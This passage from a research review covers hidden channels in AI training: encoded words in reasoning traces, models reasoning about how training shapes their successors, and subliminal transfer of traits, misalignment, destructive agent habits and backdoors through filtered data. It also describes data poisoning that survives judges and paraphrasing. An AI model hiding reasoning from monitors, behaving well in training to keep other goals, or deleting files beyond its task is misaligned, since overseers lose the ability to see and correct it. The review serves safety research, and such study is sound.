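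Alternatively, the words may be useful to the model, perhaps by storing an intermediate result or marking a change of approach. The shift in "watchers" fits this reading better, since the word came to stand for something the model often reasoned about. But that makes it jargon rather than a cipher, so a person can learn to read it. Counts of how often a word occurs and what it refers to cannot show whether a model needs it. Testing that would require replacing or removing the word to see whether the answers change, as Skaf and colleagues did with "R" and "L".

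A student would learn the habit either way. A filter for rare words would remove "overshadows" from the training data but not "watchers".

### Pressure and control in production models

Some developers have scored the traces of models they release, which matters because penalties can produce codes. DeepSeek did so mildly when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. OpenAI has a policy against grading traces during reinforcement learning, but it disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally done so in some training runs. The affected models include GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear sign that their traces had become less useful for monitoring, though it could not rule out harder-to-measure effects. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer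 judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

Current models may also have too little control over their traces to deliberately hide much in them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats this limitation as reassuring, but it may not last. Pre-deployment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

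One change is in how much a model needs to write. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, describes how, without writing out steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributes part of Astra's improvement to a technique that also makes it reveal less of its thinking.

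A model that can reason without writing down its steps has less need for a code, and those steps cannot reach a successor through the text. But silent reasoning could also make hidden content easier to produce. In experiments by Schulz and colleagues, models could hide values they had already worked out, but failed when they needed the hidden text as working memory. A model that can work out more silently has more finished results it could hide.

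### Motive and messages to successors

A model that can hide a message may have no reason to send one. The most direct evidence on motive comes from OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, which reports that during reinforcement learning the model sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models.

OpenAI sorts the examples into six kinds. In one, the model avoided behaviour that training could reinforce. In another, it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. In the other four kinds, it thought about how training might favour one forecast over another, added warnings or disclosures with training in mind, inferred from its own behaviour what training had rewarded, or asked that its outputs stay out of training or that an attempt receive a negative reward.

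None of the six kinds is a hidden message to a successor. A warning or a request to be left out of the training data is an open attempt to influence training, and it works only if a developer can read it. The examples do show that a model may take into account that training will act on its behaviour, which is one precondition for deliberately trying to influence a successor. People found these examples by recognising what the model was doing, so the examples can't rule out hidden messages.

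GLM-5.3, a model from another company, reasons in a similar way. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found transcripts in which the model appeared to consider that its outputs might serve as fine-tuning data, as traces from the earlier GLM-5.2 already have. The transcripts came from standard evaluations that did not mention training or future models.

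In the examples Højmark and Newman collected, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that it was protecting the goals its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards and graders, which also became more common in o3 during reinforcement learning.

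Reasoning about graders or oversight can disappear from traces for unclear reasons. In an OpenAI test where a model is under pressure to falsify records, 54.9% of o3's traces mentioned graders or oversight late in reinforcement learning, compared with 2.7% for the released model. Falsification had also become rare by then. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it.

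To communicate with its successor, a teacher would need messaging but not hidden reasoning, and models learn messaging far more easily. The successor would also have to be able to read the teacher's code. Whenever Schulz and colleagues decoded a message, the decoder (a program or a fresh copy of the model) had the rule for reading it. They did not test whether a teacher and a successor could arrive at the same code without a description of it, or whether a successor could learn to read one just by training on the teacher's traces.

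## How a student picks up traits its training text never mentions

Subliminal learning does not require the teacher and student to share a code. In the standard demonstration, researchers give a teacher model a system prompt (an instruction that precedes every conversation) such as "You love cats." They ask it to continue thousands of short number sequences and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt, and ask it to name its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The model named a cat 2% of the time before training and 67.7% afterwards.

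### Why a shared start matters

Part of the explanation is a short calculus argument that applies to any network if the teacher and student start from the same weights.

Let the base model have weights $\theta_0$ and let the teacher be the base model plus a small change $d$. Let $f(\theta)$ be a model's outputs on the training prompts, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. $J$ gives the sensitivity of each output to each weight, so for a small change

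$$f(\theta_0 + d) \approx f(\theta_0) + Jd.$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and learns to imitate the teacher by reducing the squared difference between their outputs,

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0 + d)\rvert^2.$$

At $\theta_0$ the gradient of this loss is approximately $-J^\top J d$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

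$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J d.$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's own change is

$$d \cdot \Delta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\,\lvert Jd\rvert^2.$$

Because a squared length cannot be negative, to first order the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever $d$ has any effect on the outputs. This holds whatever the prompts are about.

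Now suppose the teacher acquired $d$ through one small gradient step on a loss of its own, $L_T$, which is low when the model names owls. Then $d = -\varepsilon \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$ for some small positive $\varepsilon$, and the student's step changes $L_T$ by about

$$\nabla L_T \cdot \Delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lvert Jd\rvert^2 \le 0.$$

Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore lowers the student's loss for naming owls, or at worst leaves it unchanged, even though the student never trains on that loss.

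In a network with two weights and one output, where $J = (1, 0.5)$ and $d = (0.2, 0.4)$, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by $Jd = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. The student moves along $J^\top J d = (0.4, 0.2)$, whose inner product with $d$ is $0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16$, or $0.4^2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step is $(0.04, 0.02)$.

If training continues until the outputs match, the student's total change is $(0.32, 0.16)$. The student then gives exactly the teacher's output but has different weights. Suppose the answer to a question about owls has sensitivities $(1, 2)$, the direction of the teacher's own step. The teacher's answer has shifted by 1.0 and the student's by 0.64, so the student has picked up about two thirds of the trait. But an answer with sensitivities $(-1, 1)$ has shifted by 0.2 in the teacher and by −0.16 in the student. The guarantee covers the loss that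 the teacher trained on, but not all of the teacher's other traits.

This transfer depends largely on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. A student that starts from different weights has different sensitivities, say $(1, -1)$. If its output also falls short of the teacher's by 0.4, training moves it along $(0.4, -0.4)$, whose inner product with $d$ is −0.08, so imitating the teacher moves it away from the teacher's trait.

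The derivation also needs $d$ to be small, but a long run of reinforcement learning may take a teacher far from its base model. It assumes plain gradient descent on all the weights. The guarantee can fail with Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, because it rescales the update to each weight separately, and with LoRA, because it restricts which weight changes are possible. When the student trains on sampled text instead of the teacher's exact outputs, the result holds only on average over many tokens. A teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt has the same weights as the base model, so there is no $d$ unless some change of weights would have the same effect as the prompt.

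A small image classifier shows the effect clearly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment from Cloud and colleagues' original study of subliminal learning. The teacher has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs left out of its training loss. A student with the teacher's initial weights is trained only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it learns to recognise digits. Blank and colleagues report that the student's accuracy is above 50%, compared with 10% for guessing, and that Cloud and colleagues saw an effect after a single step of gradient descent.

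Language models also mostly need to start from the same model as their teacher to pick up its traits. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on numbers generated by the seven-billion-parameter model, the students' rate of naming cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. With a million sequences, Feng and colleagues got a weak effect across model families. A Llama student went from never naming a cat in 1,000 answers to naming one in a few percent of answers, while a Qwen student with the same data and settings did so in 57% to 80%.

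### Which tokens carry the trait

The derivation does not show which parts of the text matter, or what changes inside a language model. A teacher that loves cats and one that loves owls would write the same digit at most positions in a sequence. Schrodi and colleagues looked for the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and called them divergence tokens. They then trained students with those positions left out of the loss, which removed most of the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026).

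That result makes sense, because a digit that every teacher would have written gives no information about which trait the teacher had. It shows where the signal is, but not how learning to write a 7 instead of a 3 could change an answer about animals.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, propose a direct link between number tokens and a trait such as loving owls, which they call token entanglement. A language model computes the score for each token as an inner product $w_j \cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's internal state and $w_j$ is a fixed list of numbers for token $j$. *Was It Owl a Dream* explains that these lists cannot all be independent, because the state has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Moving $h$ towards $w_{\text{owl}}$ therefore raises the score for "owl" and for every token whose list overlaps with it. In Zur and colleagues' main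 experiment, raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087", and a prompt containing "087" could make the model favour owls. On this account, a teacher that loves owls would write "087" slightly more often than usual, and a student that learned to do the same would start to favour owls.

The evidence that output overlap carries hidden traits is mixed. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a causal test in which the trait is a preference for one token and the training loss leaves that token out. Removing the overlap between the token's list and those of its closest neighbours cut hidden transfer almost to zero. Open transfer of the same trait survived, and a random edit had no effect. Output overlap can therefore carry a trait. However, Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi's team still saw subliminal learning in students trained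 without any entangled tokens, so number sequences must carry traits in some other way.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that a "link" between an animal and a number can mean at least four different things. Some models also split a number into several tokens, which can distort measurements of the link. In two Qwen models, an apparent reversal of the link disappeared once the researchers compared only numbers with the same token count.

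### Log-linearity

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* gives a more general account, which also covers its method of selecting examples from an existing dataset. The theory assumes that log-probabilities are approximately linear. Let $s$ be a system prompt, $p$ a user's prompt and $r$ a response. Then

$$\log \pi(r \mid p, s) \approx \psi(s) \cdot \phi(p, r),$$

where $\psi$ is a list of numbers that depends only on the system prompt and $\phi$ is one that depends only on the prompt and response.

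Each example in the dataset has a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected response $r^-$. The method scores the example by how much the system prompt strengthens the teacher's preference:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}.$$

If the teacher favours $r^+$ by 2 to 1 without the system prompt and by 3 to 1 with it, the score is $\ln 3 - \ln 2$, or about 0.41. The researchers adjust the scores for length, keep the highest-scoring examples and train the student to prefer $r^+$ to $r^-$.

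Under the linear assumption, $w$ is the inner product of $\phi(p, r^+) - \phi(p, r^-)$ with the shift in $\psi$ that the system prompt causes. Training on an example pushes the student along $\phi(p, r^+) - \phi(p, r^-)$. Over many selected examples, the unrelated parts of these pushes tend to cancel and the remainder points towards $\psi(s)$, so the student comes to behave as if it had the system prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on selected examples strengthens the trait more than training on a random subset does.

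The same reasoning applies to number sequences. A teacher with a system prompt samples its text from $\pi(\cdot \mid p, s)$, so its text is on average more probable with the system prompt than without it. The average difference in log-probability is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Sampling from the teacher therefore produces the kind of examples that researchers pick out in selection, those whose probability the system prompt raises most.

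Selected examples can pass traits to unrelated models, while number sequences barely do. This is probably because different models represent the relations between ordinary sentences similarly, but the link between "087" and owls is specific to one set of weights. If so, reasoning traces could carry traits in both ways, since they contain both meaningful prose and arbitrary choices.

### Steering vectors

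Blank and colleagues looked at what changes inside the student. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. To find the vector for a system prompt, Blank's team averaged the teacher's activations under the trait prompt and subtracted the average under a neutral one. They found the student's vector by subtracting the base model's average activations from the student's.

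The two vectors became closely aligned over the first 1,000 training steps, while students of a neutral teacher showed almost no alignment. To test whether the vector caused the transfer, the researchers intervened at both ends:

- They removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, with the system prompt still in place. Students of this teacher acquired almost none of the trait.
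- They added the vector to a model without the system prompt and trained students on its numbers. These students did acquire the trait.
- They reset the trained student's activations along its own vector to the base model's values. This removed more than half of the trait.

Adding the vector to the base model at a single token position also made the teacher's number sequences more probable, closing about 32% of the gap between having no system prompt and having the real one. A student can therefore reduce its loss on the numbers by learning the vector, which also changes its answers about animals. Random vectors passed from teacher to student in the same way, but they produced no recognisable trait.

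On this account, a trait should transfer only if a steering vector can produce it. Among 16 animals, steering strength correlated with transfer strength at 0.75, and the four animals that steering could not produce (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not transfer. But Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer of rabbits and frogs in the same Qwen model by tuning the learning rate. Either the steering test missed vectors that can produce these traits, or a trait can sometimes transfer without such a vector.

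Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared the steering-vector and entangled-token explanations in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. For each of 30 traits in a category, they measured how much training on one teacher's data changed the student's probability of naming every other trait, and they repeated this in twelve settings. The effect of steering with the teacher's vector correlated with the measured transfer at 0.35 to 0.81, while the correlations for two measures based on entangled tokens were mostly near zero. These results favour the steering-vector explanation, though they are only correlations.

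In about 75% of their cases, the student gained more of some other trait than of the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that loved emerald made its student favour green. The student in the two-weight example also moves partly in the teacher's direction and partly elsewhere. Similarly, Amjith and colleagues found that students of teachers that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of teachers that loved cats and 8% for the original model. The students had learned more about cats in general than about their teachers' attitude to them.

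Steering vectors do not fully explain how traits transfer. The student's vector accounts for only part of its preference for cats. In the digit classifier, training only the biases (the constants that each layer adds) produced no transfer.

### The dispute over low-rank training

Blank and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 8, as in most experiments with open-weight models. Large developers often update all the weights, so it matters whether the effect depends on LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with different LoRA ranks on 10,000 number sequences each. The table shows how often the students named the teacher's animal.

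| LoRA rank | Cat | Owl | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.5% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 0.8% | 16.6% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 10.9% | 22.8% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 16.1% | 21.1% |
| 64 | 10.6% | 21.4% | 35.3% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 13.5% | 71.9% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 29.3% |
| 512 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 6.5% |

Transfer rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, because a network has to fit the distribution of digits in a way that involves the trait only when it is too constrained to learn the distribution directly.

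Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends on context. Students of a wolf-loving teacher, trained with LoRA rank 32 and Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but only 12.9% under an empty one. Applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. They therefore describe subliminal learning as an unstable channel.

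Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning, in three models, but they interpret this differently. They think the trait fails to appear because the vector is too weak to change behaviour noticeably. When they used steered teachers, fully fine-tuned students still learned the vector, though more weakly and less consistently. The dependence on low rank is expected under their mechanism, because adding one vector is a simple change that LoRA can easily make. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* offers a similar hypothesis about a related effect: constrained methods such as LoRA amplify a model's existing features because they have little room to build new ones.

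Feng and colleagues showed that both groups had used too little data to see the effect under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues had also used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need higher rates. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared, and transfer declined steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 sequences, the rank-1 student named a cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, students acquired the trait strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning needed a million sequences to transfer a preference for dogs.

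The sequences had to be different from one another. High-rank students picked up the trait less from 10,000 sequences seen 40 times than from 25,800 seen twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset, but that with a large one it is simpler to learn the underlying pattern, which includes the trait. Penalties on large weight changes had a similar effect, raising the rate for cats at rank 256 from almost nothing to between 71% and 79% on 10,000 sequences.

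The amount of data also helps settle a disagreement about optimisers. Blank and colleagues had found that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, but Nief and colleagues had found that it does not. Feng and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent when they trained on 100,000 different sequences, but not when they repeated 10,000 sequences over the same number of steps.

Subliminal learning can occur without LoRA, although LoRA makes it much easier to produce. The steering-vector account still partly holds, because the weight change in full fine-tuning can include a simple component mixed with many others. In a student that had learned a preference for owls through full fine-tuning on a million sequences, the change was spread over many directions. Keeping only the strongest direction in each matrix left almost none of the trait, but scaling that direction up to the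 size of the full change restored more than half of it.

Traits also seem to transfer more strongly when training can change only some of a network's layers. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that AI agents found this effect when they restricted high-rank LoRA to the first half of the layers, and a follow-up confirmed it for all five traits tested.

### What each account predicts for reasoning traces

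If Nief and colleagues were right, full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, would carry little risk, and developers who use LoRA could reduce the risk by changing the rank or the system prompt. Blank and colleagues' account predicts that full fine-tuning shifts the successor only when it is closely related to the teacher, and that the shift is weak and might not show in behaviour. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the shift can become strong with enough varied data.

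Reasoning datasets are large enough for this kind of transfer to matter. If each number sequence takes about 40 tokens, 500,000 of them come to about 20 million tokens, while DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set had about 4.3 billion. Under the log-linear account, traits could pass through the meaning of the text even to a successor trained on another company's traces.

The effect's dependence on context gives developers little protection. When Nief and colleagues trained students with an empty system prompt, the effect became tied to the special tokens that mark conversation turns, and those tokens are normally present in deployment too.

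Other differences make transfer in practice less likely than the number experiments suggest. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate at which the trait was strongest, while a developer would choose one that gives good performance. When Feng and colleagues chose the rate with the lowest loss on new sequences, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank. Real teachers also get their traits from training, not from a system prompt. Blank and colleagues found weaker transfer from a fine-tuned teacher, whose student named a cat only 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data.

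Findings about simple preferences may also not apply to more complicated behaviour. Feng and colleagues tested a teacher with a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it answer in French when a question contained a woman's name. LoRA students acquired the rule from 90,740 number sequences, most strongly at ranks 3 to 8. Fully fine-tuned students did not acquire it at any learning rate, although they matched the teacher's probabilities for the numbers as closely as the LoRA students did. It is unknown whether they would acquire it with ten times the data, as they did with animal preferences.

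## Experiments on traits carried by reasoning traces and ordinary prose

Number sequences have almost no meaning, so results with them may not hold for text that contains an argument. Cloud and colleagues' original study also tested code and reasoning traces, which are closer to real training data. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) summarise the study's design in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. A teacher model with either a preference or misaligned (harmful or dishonest) behaviour wrote numbers, code or reasoning traces. Cloud and colleagues filtered out explicit and subtle references to the trait and trained a student model on what was left.

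### Mathematical reasoning as the carrier

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) describe students that became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's reasoning traces. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) write that number sequences from an owl-loving teacher made students choose owls 48 percentage points more often, but that with code and mathematical reasoning the strength of the effect varied by trait.

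OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service the original study used, so nobody can repeat the study's main experiments exactly. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced only the number experiment, on open-weight models.

Zhao and Zhong come closest to replicating the preference result with reasoning. In one of their experiments, copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each with a system prompt favouring one of 30 animals, wrote worked solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A filter removed explicit mentions of the trait, and fresh copies of the model were then trained on the filtered solutions. Animals similar to the teacher's favourite gained more probability than dissimilar ones. The solutions therefore carried information about the trait, but the gain in probability does not show that the students named a different favourite after training.

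To test misalignment directly, Askin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful medical or sports advice until it gave harmful but coherent answers to 83.3% of test questions, up from 6.7%. Student models trained on this teacher's solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, gave such answers 25.6% of the time. The rate was 57.6% for students trained on the teacher's answers to a broad range of ordinary questions, even though a judge model had removed the harmful answers and there were only about a sixth as many examples as in the mathematics set.

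The 6.7% figure is for the original model, so fine-tuning on mathematics might itself have weakened the students' safety training. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because training misaligned students on an aligned teacher's outputs made them safer with every kind of data the researchers tried, including mathematics.

The text does not have to come from the teacher. The rate was 24.5% under on-policy distillation, where the students wrote their own solutions, and 21.8% with the dataset's reference solutions and the teacher's full probabilities.

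Ordinary reasoning distillation also changes behaviour, but the cause is harder to identify. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared students of reasoning teachers with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On harmless prompts, stereotyped responses rose from 4.91% to 10.50% and toxic ones from 17.72% to 20.28%. The students also leaked less private information. There was no comparison between filtered traces from teachers with and without the bias, so these changes could come from open imitation or from learning to reason at length.

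### Records of agents' actions

Developers also train models on records of AI agents at work. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for tasks that called for no deletion. They discarded every plan that contained a destructive word or tool, leaving 64 to 245 plans, depending on the run.

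On ambiguous tasks such as "Dealing with a suspicious file", students of this teacher chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks also did so 16.4% of the time, so part of the increase was unrelated to deletion and came from the teachers' short plans, which committed to an action at once.

A second test let the agents look around before acting and executed their commands. The deletion teacher's students acted destructively first in 24.9% of episodes, compared with about 5% for students of two harmless teachers. The deletion teacher's students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes.

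The surviving plans used less consequential tools than those of a control teacher trained on reversible versions of the same tasks. A student that copied these visible choices should have become more cautious, so the difference does not explain the result. Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the trait. The plans averaged 9 to 14 words, far shorter than a reasoning trace, and in the first test the rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs.

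### Normal-looking answers that cross model families

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change the models that learn from it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied a form that uses ordinary answers to Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general instructions. The teacher, Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, answered briefly under a system prompt that favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers then removed answers that referred to the favoured subject or showed any detectable sympathy for it.

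Students from other model families still acquired the preference. After training on Gemma's pro-Reagan answers, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of replies to questions about its favourite, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 74%. For Catholicism, the figures were 12% and 40%. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the system prompt never named either.

The team tried eleven treatments of the data, including a control that removed a random tenth of it. The other ten were two word-frequency filters, two judge models, paraphrasing by another model, four methods that look for outliers in numerical representations of the text, and a classifier trained on samples of the poisoned data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the subject after three of these treatments. The judge was told the subject and how the poisoning worked.

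| Subject | Random tenth removed | Informed judge | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each rate is based on about 50 questions, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and many of the differences may be noise. Paraphrasing lowered all four rates but brought only the rate for Stalin close to zero. In GPT-4.1 mini, the classifier reduced mentions of Stalin to 0%, but the rates for the other three preferences stayed between 34% and 56%.

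Mixing in clean data weakened the effect. A set of 5,000 examples with 2,000 poisoned worked about as well as a set of 10,000 with 4,000 poisoned, so the proportion of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. A developer who combines traces from several teachers may therefore dilute any one teacher's influence.

### Faint associations in the text

The team had reported the effect earlier in *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), where they acknowledged that it was not strictly subliminal because some answers still had loose associations with the subject. The pro-Catholic teacher's metaphor for homework was "A thorny crown", and the pro-British teacher compared winter to a tweed cloak. Students also sometimes preferred something close to the intended subject. Some trained on pro-Catholic answers preferred Eastern Orthodoxy, and some trained on pro-Stalin answers preferred Lenin.

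These near misses and the influence of the prompts are both what one would expect if the students had learned a general drift in meaning. With 5,000 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, Gemma-3-12B named Catholicism more than half the time, but with moderately open-ended ones the rate was below 20%. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from their pretraining data, which would let the signal cross model families and survive rewording. The log-linear account of selected examples leads to much the same prediction.

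One of their experiments is harder to explain by associations alone. They steered a smaller Gemma model towards the favoured subject and left its answers unfiltered, so the sentiment was often obvious. Students of this teacher named the subject or something close to it less than 20% of the time in most settings. If only associations mattered, more obvious ones should have worked better. The comparison is inexact because the teachers differed, but the result suggests that a consistent pattern across many answers matters more than the visible sentiment of each answer.

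Transfer also does not require associations in meaning when teacher and student are the same model, since Gisler and colleagues found transfer through faithful paraphrases of fixed sentences. Such associations are most plausible as an explanation for transfer between model families. A derivation in algebra would leave little room for them compared with reasoning about policy or personal advice.

### Same or different base model

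For traits without such associations, the experiments mostly confirm that teacher and student need a common base. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters in a list of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated Alpaca instructions in ordinary prose, and removed examples that mentioned letters or spelling. A fresh copy of Qwen trained on the remaining answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at letter counting. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

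Nemotron-3-Nano, a model from another family, scored 9.5% after training on the letter-counting teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the control answers. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill. A preference for Catholicism may transfer between model families because many models associate it with the same words and images, but no comparable association links the style of a general answer to skill at counting letters.

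The agent experiments provide only weak evidence that the deletion trait itself crossed between families. Qwen2.5-7B students of the Llama deletion teacher chose a destructive action first 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen. But this gain of 9.3 points is smaller than the 15.2 points that Llama students gained from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and one of the three Qwen students fell well below the original model.

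A different random seed may be enough to weaken the connection between teacher and student. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined 102 teachers with a preference for dogs, fine-tuned from the small model Pythia-160M. The strength of a teacher's preference explained 73.8% of the variance in how its students ranked when they started from the same model, but only 12.2% to 43.8% when they started from versions of Pythia with other random seeds.

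For successors trained on other companies' traces, such as the K2 models, associations in meaning are therefore the likelier route.

### How much of a trait the student receives

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured transfer as a fraction of the change in the teacher. Let $t_0$ and $t$ be the rates at which the teacher shows the behaviour before and after the researchers alter it. Let $s_0$ and $s$ be the rates for students trained on its output before and after the change. The transfer ratio is

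$$\tau = \frac{s - s_0}{t - t_0},$$

which is 0 if nothing passes on and 1 if the student changes as much as the teacher.

The behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. A model's tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to one direction in its activations, and the researchers weakened this tendency in the teachers by subtracting a multiple of that direction from their activations. Each teacher then answered the same harmless prompts, drawn from a pool of 1,000, and the researchers trained students of the same base model on the answers. Without this steering, the Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 teachers complied with 1% and 4% of 100 harmful requests, and their students with 2% and 6%.

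| Steering strength | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-2 student | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama-2 transfer ratio | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

For Qwen at the strongest setting, the ratio is $(60 - 6)/(92 - 4)$, or 0.61. Qwen students became steadily more compliant as their teachers did, but Llama students barely changed until the teacher complied with almost everything. A test with a mildly altered teacher could therefore miss a transfer that appears when the teacher is altered more. König and colleagues suspect that Llama-2's safety training is harder to undo, but they did not test this.

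The steered teachers may also have answered harmless questions in a visibly different way, for example with fewer warnings, and those answers could have stayed in the data because the researchers removed only broken or repetitive responses. The researchers did not try steering in random directions, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the teacher in any direction.

The same calculation lets us compare other experiments. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, the ratio is about 0.25 for mathematical solutions and 0.66 for broad prose, taking the original model as the starting point for both teacher and student. It is also about 0.25 for the letter-counting students above. When Dubiński and colleagues restricted LoRA to the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, the ratio roughly doubled. The ratio therefore depends on the text and the training method as well as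 on the two models.

### From test traits to real successors

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* points out that most follow-up studies used teachers with a system prompt. The misalignment, deletion and letter-counting experiments all used fine-tuned teachers instead, and transfer was substantial in all of them. But each teacher had learned one narrow behaviour from brief fine-tuning, and the traits of a production model may be less concentrated.

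Transfer also failed in some models. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral-8B with either numbers or chess moves. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on data meant to carry a preference for a politician raised mentions of Trump from 0.06% to about 78%, but students of teachers with preferences for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than control students did. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, although Zhao and Zhong later measured shifts in the same model's probabilities. A model may therefore move slightly towards a trait without changing its answers. Both null results came from training on 10,000 sequences per trait, and Feng and colleagues' work suggests that more data or a different learning rate might change them.

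Animal preferences are easy to measure but say little about whether a complicated or conditional behaviour can pass on. Dubiński and colleagues tried harder cases:

- **A new skill.** The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. Its student explained 38% of the variance in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher, but only when it trained on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained on the sampled text learned the format of the answers and nothing useful about their values.
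- **A hidden rule.** As in Feng and colleagues' backdoor test, the teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its probabilities for number sequences did so in 23.5% of such cases and never otherwise. With sampled numbers alone, the rate peaked at 17.0% and needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.
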